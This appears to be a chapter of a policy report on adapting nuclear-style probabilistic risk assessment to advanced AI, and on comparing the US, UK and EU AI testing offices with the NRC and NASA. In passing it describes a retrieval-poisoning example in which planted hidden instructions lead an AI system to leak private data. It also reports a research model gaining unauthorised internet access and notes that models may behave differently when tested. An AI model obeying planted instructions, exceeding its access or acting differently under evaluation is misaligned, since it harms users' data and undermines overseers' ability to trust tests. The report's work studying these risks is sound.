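Researchers have tried to adapt the older agencies' methods to advanced AI, often using WASH-1400 as their precedent. Most of the serious attempts date from 2025 and 2026. The results so far are a detailed procedure for assessing AI systems, a few quantitative models of cyberattacks, and early safety cases at OpenAI.

### PRA for AI

The fullest adaptation of the nuclear method comes from Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*. A nuclear PRA starts with pumps and valves, but nobody can take a modern AI model apart into components with known failure rates. The framework starts instead with a list of features, in four groups:

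- capabilities, such as planning
- domain knowledge, such as biochemistry
- affordances, meaning the tools and access the system has, such as an internet connection
- impact domains, meaning the parts of the world that could suffer, such as financial markets

Assessors take each feature in turn and ask what harm would become possible if it reached its highest plausible level while the others stayed the same. They consider harm from competence, when a system succeeds at something people don't want, and from incompetence, when it fails at something they do want. More thorough assessments also examine combinations, because planning ability, knowledge of computer security and privileged access to a network may be far more dangerous together than separately.

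Assessors next trace a pathway from the feature to the harm. In one of the paper's examples, an AI system can add outside documents to its reference library. Someone plants a document containing hidden instructions, and the system files it. Weeks later, the system retrieves it, follows the instructions and sends private data to a stranger. Assessors can work forwards from the feature, as in an event tree, or backwards from the harm, as in a fault tree.

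They then choose a severity band and a likelihood band. A fixed table converts the two into a rating from 0 to 9. The last two columns below show the ratings for two of the nine likelihood bands.

| Severity | Deaths, at least | Rating if the chance is 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | Rating if the chance is 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal but non-trivial | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Tragic | 20 | 5 | 1 |
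| Severe | 700 | 6 | 2 |
| Devastating | 40,000 | 7 | 4 |
| Extreme | 3.5 million | 8 | 5 |
| Globally catastrophic | 500 million | 9 | 7 |

The bands are deliberately wide, because a precise probability for an unprecedented event would be misleading. "Extreme" covers 3.5 million to almost 500 million deaths. The ratings roughly follow probability multiplied by deaths. Kaplan and Garrick objected to this kind of multiplication because it hides the difference between a likelier, smaller disaster and a rarer, larger one. A 1 in 100 chance of killing 700 people gets the same rating, 6, as a 1 in 100 million chance of killing 500 million.

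Finally, assessors record the evidence, assumptions and doubts behind each rating, and how much the answer would change if a key assumption were wrong. This log may be more useful than the ratings, since another team can review it line by line.

Two of the framework's rules for combining results are questionable. If team members still disagree after comparing their reasons, the framework uses the highest well-justified estimate. That guards against complacency, but a larger team will tend to report a higher risk for the same system. The second rule sets the headline rating to that of the worst scenario, whereas a nuclear PRA adds up the risk from all scenarios. Suppose a system has ten separate scenarios, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing 3.5 million people. Each scenario gets a 6, so the system gets a 6, although the combined chance of about 1 in 1,000 would get a 7.

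The tool is a spreadsheet, and the published version was still in early user testing. Wisakanto and colleagues accept that two teams using it may get different results. Specialists who reviewed the framework suggested calibration exercises for assessors, which seems wise because many experts failed the calibration test in Cooke's panels.

### How uncertainty multiplies

Assessors estimate the likelihood of a pathway by multiplying the probabilities of its steps, each calculated given that the earlier steps have happened. For example, a harmless pathway might begin with an AI assistant that sometimes picks the wrong date when booking train tickets.

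| Step | Low | Best estimate | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant picks the wrong date | 1% | 2% | 4% |
| The booking site gives no warning, if the date is wrong | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| The traveller does not notice, if there was no warning | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| All three: the traveller turns up on the wrong day | 0.005% | 0.04% | 0.32% |

The high figure for each of the three steps is four times the low one, so the high figure for the whole chain is 64 times the low one. If the errors in the three estimates are unrelated, they will partly cancel out. Treating each range as a 90% range on a logarithmic scale then gives a combined uncertainty of a factor of 2^√3, or about 3.3, either side of the best estimate. The resulting range is 0.012% to 0.13%, an elevenfold spread. But if one optimistic expert supplied all three estimates, the errors are probably in the same direction and the 64-fold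 range is more realistic.

Most of the framework's likelihood bands span a factor of ten. Multiplying three steps, each known only to within one such band, would give an estimate that spans a factor of a thousand. Splitting a problem into steps makes it easier to think about, but each extra step needs its own evidence or the final estimate becomes less certain.

### Models of AI-assisted cyberattacks

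Cybercrime is a good place to try numbers because attacks are common and leave records. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built models of nine kinds of attack. Each calculates the expected damage per year:

damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

These factors multiply, so if AI raised each of the four by only 20%, the expected damage would roughly double (1.2⁴ ≈ 2.07).

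The researchers first estimated each factor without AI, using threat reports and past cases, and had a specialist review each model. They then linked the factors to two benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), Cybench and BountyBench, in effect asking how much each factor would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve tasks of a given difficulty. Nine cybersecurity experts answered for one of the nine scenarios, discussed their disagreements and answered again, a procedure called a Delphi study. To produce more estimates, the team had language models stand in for experts, and one human specialist checked the results for implausible values. A computer then drew thousands of combinations of values from the estimated ranges.

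In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI systems of the time increased the expected damage. The estimates were significantly higher still for a future system that could reliably do every task in the benchmarks. AI did not consistently favour either skilled or unskilled attackers, and none of the four factors accounted for most of the increase.

These findings rest largely on the simulated experts. Their probability estimates were close to the human ones, but they often predicted a smaller effect on quantities such as the number of attackers. They also estimated a lower total risk than the humans did, especially for harder tasks, and with more certainty. The correct answers are unknown, so the comparison cannot show which group was right. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions at this stage.

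Cybercrime has a history to start from, but *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) points out that some AI risks, such as people losing control of an AI system, are unprecedented by definition. It concludes that early estimates must rely heavily on experts, and cites the NRC's use of expert elicitation as a success. However, the NRC could break a meltdown into failures that its experts had seen, and it is much less clear who has equivalent experience of losing control of an AI system.

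### Lessons from five industries

Murray also contributed to *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), which appeared the same month and compares risk modelling in nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations. It found that all five use deterministic requirements to rule out certain unacceptable events and probabilities to assess the remaining risks. The NRC's Part 53 is an example of this combination.

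The researchers recommend the same combination for AI, but the deterministic half is mostly missing. An engineer can work out from a reactor's design how it will behave when a pump stops. An AI model's internal logic emerges as a computer adjusts billions of numbers to fit data, so developers have no comparable design to work from. The researchers therefore want more work on AI systems with provable safety properties.

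For the probabilistic half, they suggest one possible division of labour:

- Developers build the risk models and keep them up to date, under rules set by the regulator.
- Independent experts audit the models.
- Regulators compare the results with limits on acceptable risk, chosen beforehand, when deciding whether to certify a system for release.

This arrangement uses the developers' knowledge without letting them decide what is safe enough. It resembles American reactor licensing, where owners' risk estimates were often far below the NRC's. Much would therefore depend on whether the auditors could repeat the calculations. The researchers leave policymakers to set the limits.

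Touzet and colleagues also say that risk modelling helps explain why nuclear power and aviation became so much safer. That is plausible, but both industries also gained better equipment, training and incident reporting over the same decades. Banks had elaborate risk models before the 2008 financial crisis, and these did not prevent it.

### Safety cases at OpenAI

A safety case starts with a claim, such as "this model is safe enough to train further", breaks it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) was an early proposal to require developers to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or release. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reconsidered such proposals in light of how safety-critical industries have used safety cases.

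On 20 September 2026, OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models because a research model had gained limited internet access. Eight days later, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the company said developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains models using rewards. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admitted that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because new complexity emerges with each advance in capability. Its first guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of incidents in which a model acts against its developers' intentions.

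OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated 18 November, says the company has introduced safety cases and requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. The protections differ by stage. Researchers keep models in closed computing environments, staff test and closely monitor models in internal use, and further safeguards limit misuse after release. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a training job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

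The 35-second figure is useful evidence for a safety case because an outsider could measure it. A claim that a model has no harmful aims would be far harder to support. A safety case can also fail because one claim is false. If it needs five independent claims, each with a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is only 59%.

Wisakanto and colleagues add that the writer of a safety case may choose a narrower setting than the one in which people will use the system. A company that writes and approves its own case has an obvious reason to do so. Like Touzet and colleagues, they think safety cases should draw on risk models rather than replace them, because the writer of a safety case does not normally try to find every way things could go wrong.

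### The 2026 workshop

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) is the best survey of the unsolved problems and draws on a workshop of 22 experts. It covers AI-assisted cyberattacks, some ways of losing control of AI, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Its authors include Murray, Papadatos and Wisakanto, who built the methods, so it is a frank self-assessment rather than an outside review like the Lewis group's report on WASH-1400.

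The work is urgent partly because the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "state of the art" risk modelling without defining it, and researchers have not agreed on a definition. The workshop did not settle the matter, but participants increasingly expected to need several models. A model that helps decide whether a system has crossed a danger threshold may be poor at showing which safeguard to improve. Similar results from models with different assumptions can justify more confidence, though experts who share a mistaken belief can build it into every model.

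Some participants wanted developers to produce at least a basic risk model, which outside evaluators would be free to challenge or extend. The paper adds that no organisation should sell services to a developer and later audit that developer. This is close to what Touzet and colleagues proposed, and the two papers share authors.

### Failures nobody has listed

Jackson and colleagues argue that engineers can specify and bound the ways a reactor fails, but a general-purpose AI system can do many kinds of work in settings its developers never considered. Wisakanto and colleagues warn that an AI system may itself find a new way to fail, for instance by achieving a goal through a method nobody expected.

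Reactors do differ from AI here, but the difference is easy to exaggerate, since WASH-1400 did not list the exact sequence of events at Three Mile Island. To reduce such omissions, PRA for AI has assessors search a broad list of features instead of starting with the best-known dangers. Workshop participants suggested treating many current results as lower bounds on the risk.

PRA counts only the scenarios that analysts have listed, so it gives a lower bound on the risk. It can show that an AI system is too dangerous but not that it is safe, which makes it more useful for justifying a decision to stop than a decision to proceed. Suppose a regulator's limit is a 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophe per year. If the listed scenarios add up to 1 in 10,000, and those estimates are sound, the system is over the limit whatever the analysts have missed. If they add up to 1 in a million, the system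 may still be over the limit because of a scenario that isn't on the list.

### Systems that change within months

Part 53's five-year limit between updates would be far too long for AI, because a developer may release several new models in a year, and each could make the last assessment obsolete. Developers also have less time than rocket engineers to find and fix early faults before the product changes.

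Analysts can respond by updating the analysis after an important event, such as the release of a much more capable model or the discovery of a new kind of attack. An assumption log helps them identify which parts to redo. They can also update the cyber models by entering a new system's benchmark scores, without asking the experts to start again.

This approach works only while the benchmark can still distinguish between systems. Once AI systems solve nearly every benchmark task, a stronger system gets the same score and therefore the same estimated risk. As more attackers use AI, analysts will also find it harder to estimate what attackers could do without it. Workshop participants worried that the field had too few people and too little money to keep up. Regular updates are a good solution in principle, but they require permanent staff.

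### Safeguards with the same blind spot

Common-cause failure could be worse in AI than in reactors, because developers can copy software exactly. In the train example, suppose a second copy of the assistant replaces the booking site's warning. If the first copy misreads an unusual date format, the second will probably misread it too. If the second copy misses 90% of the first one's mistakes instead of 20%, the chance of travelling on the wrong day rises from 0.04% to 0.18%.

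According to Jackson and colleagues, most current risk models assume that their inputs are independent, but a system that is good at one step of an attack is likely to be good at others. The number of possible links between inputs also grows quickly, from 10 pairs with five inputs to 45 with ten.

Analysts can represent these links with a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability of each event depends on the events that lead to it. Several people who wrote the workshop paper had earlier proposed using one to decide when AI-enabled cyber threats cross a danger threshold. Supplying the probabilities is difficult. A yes-or-no event with three yes-or-no causes needs eight of them, and one with ten causes needs 1,024.

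Developers could get some of these numbers by experiment, for example by running the same thousand difficult cases through two safeguards and counting how many both fail to stop. Nuclear engineers have to wait for rare shared failures, so AI developers have an advantage, at least for problems that testers know how to create.

### People who adapt

Attackers change tactics when defences improve, and defenders respond, sometimes within hours. A model with one fixed route of attack leaves out this adaptation, as the bioterrorism assessment did. Some AI systems may also recognise a test and behave differently during it.

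Modellers can include a defender's responses, or simulate many attackers and defenders who react to one another. Both methods add assumptions about behaviour, which may be as hard to justify as the fixed odds they replace. Bayesian networks can include defensive measures, but a standard network cannot contain a loop in which attack and defence keep changing each other. Analysts can instead use a simpler model and revise it often.

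Frequent revision seems reasonable for common cybercrime, where new attacks soon reveal a change in tactics. It works poorly for biological attacks, which are so rare that the first sign of a change might be the disaster itself. Protections that work against many biological agents are safer there.

### Tests and real use

Benchmarks measure whether a system can do certain tasks under controlled conditions, but not how often someone will try to misuse it or whether the attempt will succeed. A poor score is also weak evidence of safety, because testers may not have found the prompts or tools that bring out the system's full ability.

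Under the 3/n rule, a system that passes all 1,000 realistic tests could still have a failure rate of up to 3 in 1,000. At a million uses a day, that rate would produce up to 3,000 failures daily. The real rate could be even higher if the tests were easier than ordinary use.

Better tests can narrow the gap. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, runs open-ended cyber tests closer to real conditions than a list of set problems. Researchers can also run randomised trials, giving only some novices an AI system and comparing how well the two groups do on a harmless version of a task. Jackson and colleagues suggest comparing such results with a risk model's estimate for the same step before adding them to the model.

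These trials could test individual steps of a pathway, as equipment records do for a fault tree, but not the whole pathway. They are probably the most promising method to borrow from the older fields because they would replace some expert guesses with measurements.

### Whether poor numbers are better than none

Critics can accept all these replies and still object that a number based on little evidence will mislead people. A hurried official may remember "1 in 10,000" and forget the thousandfold range around it. The executive summary of WASH-1400 similarly made its estimates look firmer than they were.

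Murray and colleagues argue that published numbers let experts see exactly where they disagree. Two specialists who both call an attack "unlikely" may mean 20% and 0.1%, and neither will know that they disagree until they write the figures down. If they disagree about only one step, researchers know what to study next. Two models may also give very different totals but show that the same safeguard would help most, which may be enough for a decision.

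The nuclear record partly supports this argument. The Lewis group could criticise WASH-1400 in detail because the study set out its methods and figures, and its ranking of dangers proved more useful than its estimate of total risk. But the Shuttle's history shows that a ranking can mislead if it omits the largest danger.

The argument also depends on critics being able to see the numbers. Workshop participants favoured sharing general findings widely but restricting detailed scenarios and some figures to trusted technical bodies, because a precise account of an attack could help an attacker. For the most dangerous subjects, only a few cleared specialists could then challenge the assumptions. They would need the working model as well as the final report. The health department's staff lacked the model when they tried to use the bioterrorism assessment.

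## Government AI offices compared with the older agencies

To test frontier AI models independently, a government office needs permanent staff, access to the models and the freedom to report bad news. The American, British and European AI offices differ widely in how far they meet these needs, and none matches what the NRC had before 2025.

### The American centre

The Biden administration created the US AI Safety Institute in 2023 inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to NIST. By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which uses President Trump's preferred term for AI. In Lewis's survival study, this would probably count as one office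 with three names, because it never left NIST and still tests models.

According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre makes voluntary agreements with AI developers and leads unclassified tests for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. It also checks foreign systems for backdoors, helps industry write voluntary standards, and guards against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. This last duty gives the centre a reason to favour the companies it tests. The conflict of interest is milder than the Atomic Energy Commission's because the centre does not license anyone.

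No law sets out these duties, and no company or agency has to act on the centre's findings, according to Transformer's mid-2026 article *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Congress gives the centre $10 million a year, about a hundredth of the NRC's budget. A $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years, raised the total to about $15 million in 2026. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, estimates that the centre needs at least $84 million a year for the work the administration's AI plan assigns it. IFP is campaigning for a larger budget, but its figure is close to what Britain spends.

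CAISI's staff is small but well regarded. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead work on aligning models at OpenAI. The director's job has been less stable. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became director. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head, and the centre still had no permanent director in November.

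### What the centre still publishes

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, on the security of advanced AI. It required the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. These agencies also decide which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models", and the NSA's director decides when to share the results with developers and researchers.

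A week later the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government carried out the order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected in a letter that month. He supported the NSA's role but wanted the centre to keep publishing where possible, partly because it had used its reports to warn businesses about security flaws in Chinese models (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). In August members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped.

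The US centre for AI safety still publishes some of its work, so ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, was too broad in saying that the centre had stopped publishing its research. On 17 July NIST (2026) released the centre's assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and it later published one of GLM-5.3. The centre has also issued guidance on preparing for incidents during AI training. The newest item, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), announced draft guidance on 24 November and invited comments until 22 February 2027. "Uplift" means how much more people can do with an AI system than without it, and measuring it would help fill some of the gaps in current risk models.

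The halt therefore seems to affect mainly the centre's findings on American models, so the public learns least about the most capable systems. Anyone can download the Chinese models the centre has assessed, so it doesn't need permission to test them, and criticising them doesn't embarrass any American company.

The White House has also kept private its voluntary framework for testing new models. It finalised the framework in August but had not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that it was unclear which "trusted partners" would get early access to new models. Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, sued for the documents and reached an agreement with the administration in September. The administration then declined to hand over key documents,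 according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

There are good reasons to keep some cyber tests secret; one is that a developer who knew the questions could train a model to pass. There seems to be much less reason to keep the public from knowing who tests a model, when, and what happens if it does badly. The NRC also keeps some of its security work secret, but anyone can read its licensing rules.

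### Reporting to the White House

The centre had little influence on the biggest American decisions about AI models in 2026. The Commerce Department used export controls to restrict Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, apparently only days after the centre had tested the system. According to Transformer, the outcome depended mostly on a contest among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. Semafor reported that the White House asked OpenAI in late June to limit its next model to government-approved users, and Transformer describes the centre's part in that decision as peripheral too.

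The administration's answer is to bring the centre's leaders closer to decision-makers. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reported on 12 October that three senior officials would move to the White House and report to Michael Kratsios, who runs the science office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In November two former officials, who did not want to be named, told the Associated Press that the administration had asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

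There is a reasonable case for this. An independent tester is of little use if nobody consults it, and a direct line to the president's advisers might bring the centre more money and attention. The administration also says it is taking the risks seriously in other ways. It has asked the president's science advisers for a report on them. In October it put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of AI policy, with a task force that has 120 days to report on risks and opportunities (DiMolfetta (2026), *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*). The June order aims, among other things, to strengthen cyber defences and protect American technology from adversaries (summarised in House Republican Policy Committee (2026), *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*). Involving intelligence agencies makes both easier.

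Critics fear that officials will soften or bury findings that displease the technology industry. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) goes further, arguing that cuts to agencies, contradictory policies and openness to outside interests undermine trust in the administration's ability to oversee AI at all. There is no public evidence that anyone has altered the government AI centre's findings, but outsiders would be unable to detect changes to findings that stay secret.

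White House arrangements also depend heavily on individuals. As chief of staff, Susie Wiles spent about eight months coordinating the agencies working on AI. She no longer holds the post, and The Information's *White House Moves to Fill ‘Void’ on AI and Cyber Policy* describes an attempt to fill the gap after staff upheavals. The White House pandemic office lost all its staff in similar circumstances, even though it was established by law.

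NASA kept its safety officials close to the person in charge without silencing them. Its chief engineer and chief safety officer voted against the Shuttle launch of July 2006, and the Administrator had to overrule them openly. The White House could do something similar by having the centre put a written finding on record before each decision about a model, and publishing it later with the dangerous details removed. The centre would still benefit from being close to decision-makers, and they would find it harder to ignore bad news quietly.

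### Two bills in Congress

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, drafted the Great American AI Act, which would authorise $100 million for the centre. The draft would move the centre out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department, and the centre would license independent organisations to audit AI models. Frontier developers would have to hire a licensed auditor but would not have to follow the auditor's advice. The draft would override state AI laws more broadly than most Democrats would accept, so it was very unlikely to pass in this Congress. Its sponsors had not formally introduced it by mid-2026 and were trying to pass parts of it separately.

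The more modest AI Security and Innovation Act would write the centre's existing duties into law, raise its funding to $20 million and order a study of whether the centre should leave NIST. The House Science Committee considered the bill in late June. Some members wanted to give the centre more money, but House rules stopped them from exceeding a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee. Neither bill had become law by late June, and each will lapse unless it passes before this Congress ends in early January 2027.

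A law would probably help the centre survive, since Lewis found that agencies created by law had about half the risk of closure. But it would not guarantee funding, because authorising $100 million only permits a later Congress to spend it. NASA's asteroid search was short of money for years after Congress gave it a legal goal.

The licensing provision may matter more than the $100 million. Reactor owners need the NRC's licences, but an AI company would lose little today if the centre closed. OpenAI has nevertheless asked policymakers to give the centre more money. If developers needed a licensed auditor to do business, they would have a direct interest in keeping the licensing office open. They would also have a reason to press for lenient auditors, as reactor owners have pressed the NRC.

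### Britain's institute and the European AI Office

Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2025. It is part of the government's science department and has no statute of its own, yet it survived the change from a Conservative to a Labour government in 2024. Transformer puts its funding at almost six times the American centre's, and the Associated Press at about eight times. Transformer includes the loan in the American centre's funding, so the two ratios imply similar totals for AISI, roughly $90 million (six times $15 million) and $80 million (eight times $10 million). AISI also has more than three times as many staff as the American centre.

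The UK government says AISI tests leading models before and after release. Companies give it access voluntarily. Anthropic and OpenAI have given AISI unreleased tools and details of their safeguards, and the UK government has agreements with several developers that include commitments to work with the institute (AISI). With this access, AISI has found several weaknesses that are listed in the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable. Those documents list none found by the American centre. The American centre may have found some that nobody disclosed, but the public can judge only the British record.

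AISI is not independent of politicians either. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. This supports the White House's argument that closeness to power can give technical staff more influence. AISI differs in that it still publishes its work.

The European Commission's AI Office, which opened in 2024, has much stronger formal powers. It has more than 125 staff and enforces the rules for general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, obtain access to a model for testing, and order a developer to reduce a serious risk or to restrict or withdraw a model. Fines can reach 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A panel of independent scientists can formally alert the office to a dangerous model.

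Four months is too short to tell how the Commission will use these powers, and Davis-Besse shows that a regulator can hesitate to use strong powers. The AI Office also promotes European AI, which gives it a double role like the Atomic Energy Commission's.

### The offices side by side

| Office | Legal basis | In-house expertise | Power to halt | Outside review | Publication | Insulation from the executive |
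|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US AI centre (CAISSI) | No law of its own | Small specialist staff | None | None required by law | Guidance and reviews of Chinese models | Weak, with reported White House oversight |
| UK AI Security Institute | No law of its own | More than three times the US centre's staff | None | None required by law | Research and some test results | Weak, as part of a ministry |
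| EU AI Office | AI Act | More than 125 staff | Commission can restrict or withdraw a model | Independent scientific panel | Guidance, with company secrets protected | Part of the Commission, the EU's executive |
| NRC | 1974 law | About 2,800 full-time equivalents in fiscal 2024 | Can shut down a reactor | Advisory committee required by law | Rules and the basis for licensing decisions | Five commissioners, but weaker since 2025 |
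| NASA planetary defence | Office written into law in 2022 | Very few staff, with most expertise outside | None | Auditors, and European checks of its forecasts | Orbits and impact probabilities | Weak, but it has few opponents |
| NASA safety offices | Mostly NASA's own decisions | Own staff and temporary teams | Can refuse a waiver, subject to the Administrator | Safety panel required by law | Panel's advice and many technical reports | Separate chains of command inside NASA |

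The American and British AI offices are most like NASA's planetary defence office, which also has no power to stop anything. But the NASA office can rely on astronomers around the world to check its numbers. Outsiders can test a released AI model in some ways, but they rarely see the version without safeguards, the training records or models still in development. An AI office therefore needs either more staff and legal powers than the NASA office has, or very cooperative companies.

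### Evaluators inside laboratories

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a system closer to the NRC's in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). Frontier developers would have to assess risks and accept outside testing, and evaluators would work inside their laboratories. The government could block a dangerous training run. Developers might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

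The NRC's resident inspectors see how a plant runs from day to day, and AI laboratories may need such people even more than reactors do. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks are now emerging during development, before the tests that usually come just ahead of a release. OpenAI's pause in September followed an incident during development, and an evaluator who arrived a few weeks before launch would have been too late for it.

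The work would be harder than inspecting a reactor, though. A resident inspector can look at a leaking valve and compare it with a written specification. There is no agreed specification for a safe training run, and an evaluator would mostly look at logs and dashboards that the company had built. The evaluator would therefore need the right to run separate tests and talk to staff in private. Resident inspectors also work for the NRC, which can order a shutdown. Without Amodei's proposed power to block training, an evaluator could do little more than object.

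A government could afford this, but the American centre could not on its current budget. If the centre placed two evaluators at each of six laboratories, the 12 evaluators would cost $4 million a year at the NRC's average of about a third of a million dollars per employee. That is 40% of the centre's appropriation, excluding the cost of staff to check the evaluators' reports.

Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". The worry is that rules written with the help of large companies will suit large companies. Amodei runs one of the companies that could most easily afford to comply. If compliance cost $20 million a year, it would take 0.2% of revenue from a company earning $10 billion but 20% from one earning $100 million.

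Congress could reduce this problem by covering only the most capable models, which few small companies build, and by charging smaller developers less, as it already does for advanced reactor companies. A threshold wouldn't fully solve the problem, because a growing rival would face the full cost just as it began to compete. But the waiting period would mostly hold back whichever company was ahead, so a market leader that only wanted to protect its lead would be unlikely to want one.

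Capture can also happen less visibly, when evaluators come to see things as their hosts do or hope to work for them later. An AI office would probably need to reassign its evaluators much sooner than the NRC reassigns its inspectors, and to restrict which jobs they could take next. Both measures would make the positions even harder to fill.

### Pay

Most American civil servants can't earn much more than about $200,000 a year, and AI companies often pay experienced researchers several times that. The older agencies had an easier time hiring, because astronomers mostly work for universities and observatories, and the pay gap for nuclear engineers was usually smaller. This difference may mean that an AI office will always be short of people who understand the newest systems.

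Christiano's presence at the American centre and the size of AISI show that some good researchers will accept less money for this work. A small office needs only dozens of them. Congress could also allow higher salaries, and IFP suggests a foundation that would raise money to bring talent to NIST. But if AI companies paid into such a foundation, part of the testers' pay would come from the companies they test.

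Recruiting from the companies also causes political trouble. Burns had the technical background the centre needed, but having worked at Anthropic apparently helped to end the appointment within a week. Higher pay would not fix that. A fixed term for the director, with dismissal only for cause, might help a little, though the NRC's commissioners had that protection and Christopher Hanson was still dismissed.

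### Access

An AI office that depends on voluntary access has to stay on good terms with the companies it tests. It may hesitate to publish a harsh finding if the company could refuse to share its next model. Nuclear regulators don't have this problem, because a reactor owner who refuses to admit an inspector risks losing the licence.

AISI's record is the best evidence that an office can get access without legal powers. Companies gave it unreleased material because its testers found faults they wanted to fix. But this mostly shows that willing companies will cooperate, and a company in financial trouble or with something to hide might not. A legal right to test, like the European one, would be useful mainly in those cases, and companies might be more open if they knew the office could demand the material anyway.

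### Speed

Part 53, the NRC's new licensing route, took effect seven years after Congress ordered it. AI changes so quickly that detailed rules written at that pace could easily be obsolete before they applied, and might force companies to keep running tests that no longer measured anything useful.

This is a strong argument against copying the NRC's rulebook but a weaker one against copying its powers. When the NRC found operators asleep at Peach Bottom, it could order a shutdown without first writing a new rule. An AI law could set out general duties and powers and leave the tests to guidance that staff revise every few months. AISI wants to develop best practice with companies first and turn it into formal standards later, which is sensible as long as someone can eventually require companies that lag behind to follow it.

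Continuity is also more valuable when the technology changes fast, because a new director may need months just to learn what the current models can do. The American centre had two directors and an acting director between April and July 2026.

### How safe is safe enough

The NRC can check a reactor against the agency's safety goals, but no government has a similar limit for AI. The EU requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks, but it does not set a maximum probability of disaster. The American threshold for a "covered frontier model" determines which models the government examines and does not limit how dangerous they are allowed to be.

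Borrowing the NRC's number would not work well. Applied to an AI disaster that could strike anywhere in the United States, its limit of 5 in 10 million per year on a person's risk of prompt death would allow:

- a disaster that killed one American in 100, or about 3.4 million people, with a probability of up to 1 in 20,000 per year
- a disaster that killed everyone in the country, with a probability of up to 1 in 2 million per year

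Most people would probably find the first limit far too lenient. Nobody could show from experience that a system met the second, because the 3/n rule would require 6 million years without a disaster. Setting a stricter limit for larger disasters, as in Farmer's curve, would address the leniency but make compliance even harder to prove.

American regulators licensed reactors for decades without safety goals, relying on their list of design-basis accidents. An AI regulator could start with conditions that an evaluator can check. For instance, it could require developers to be able to halt a training job within a set time, keep frontier training off the live internet and report every escape attempt within a day. These conditions would cover only the dangers somebody had thought of, and a company could meet all of them and still build something catastrophic. But a regulator could enforce them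 now, while governments argue about a numerical safety goal.
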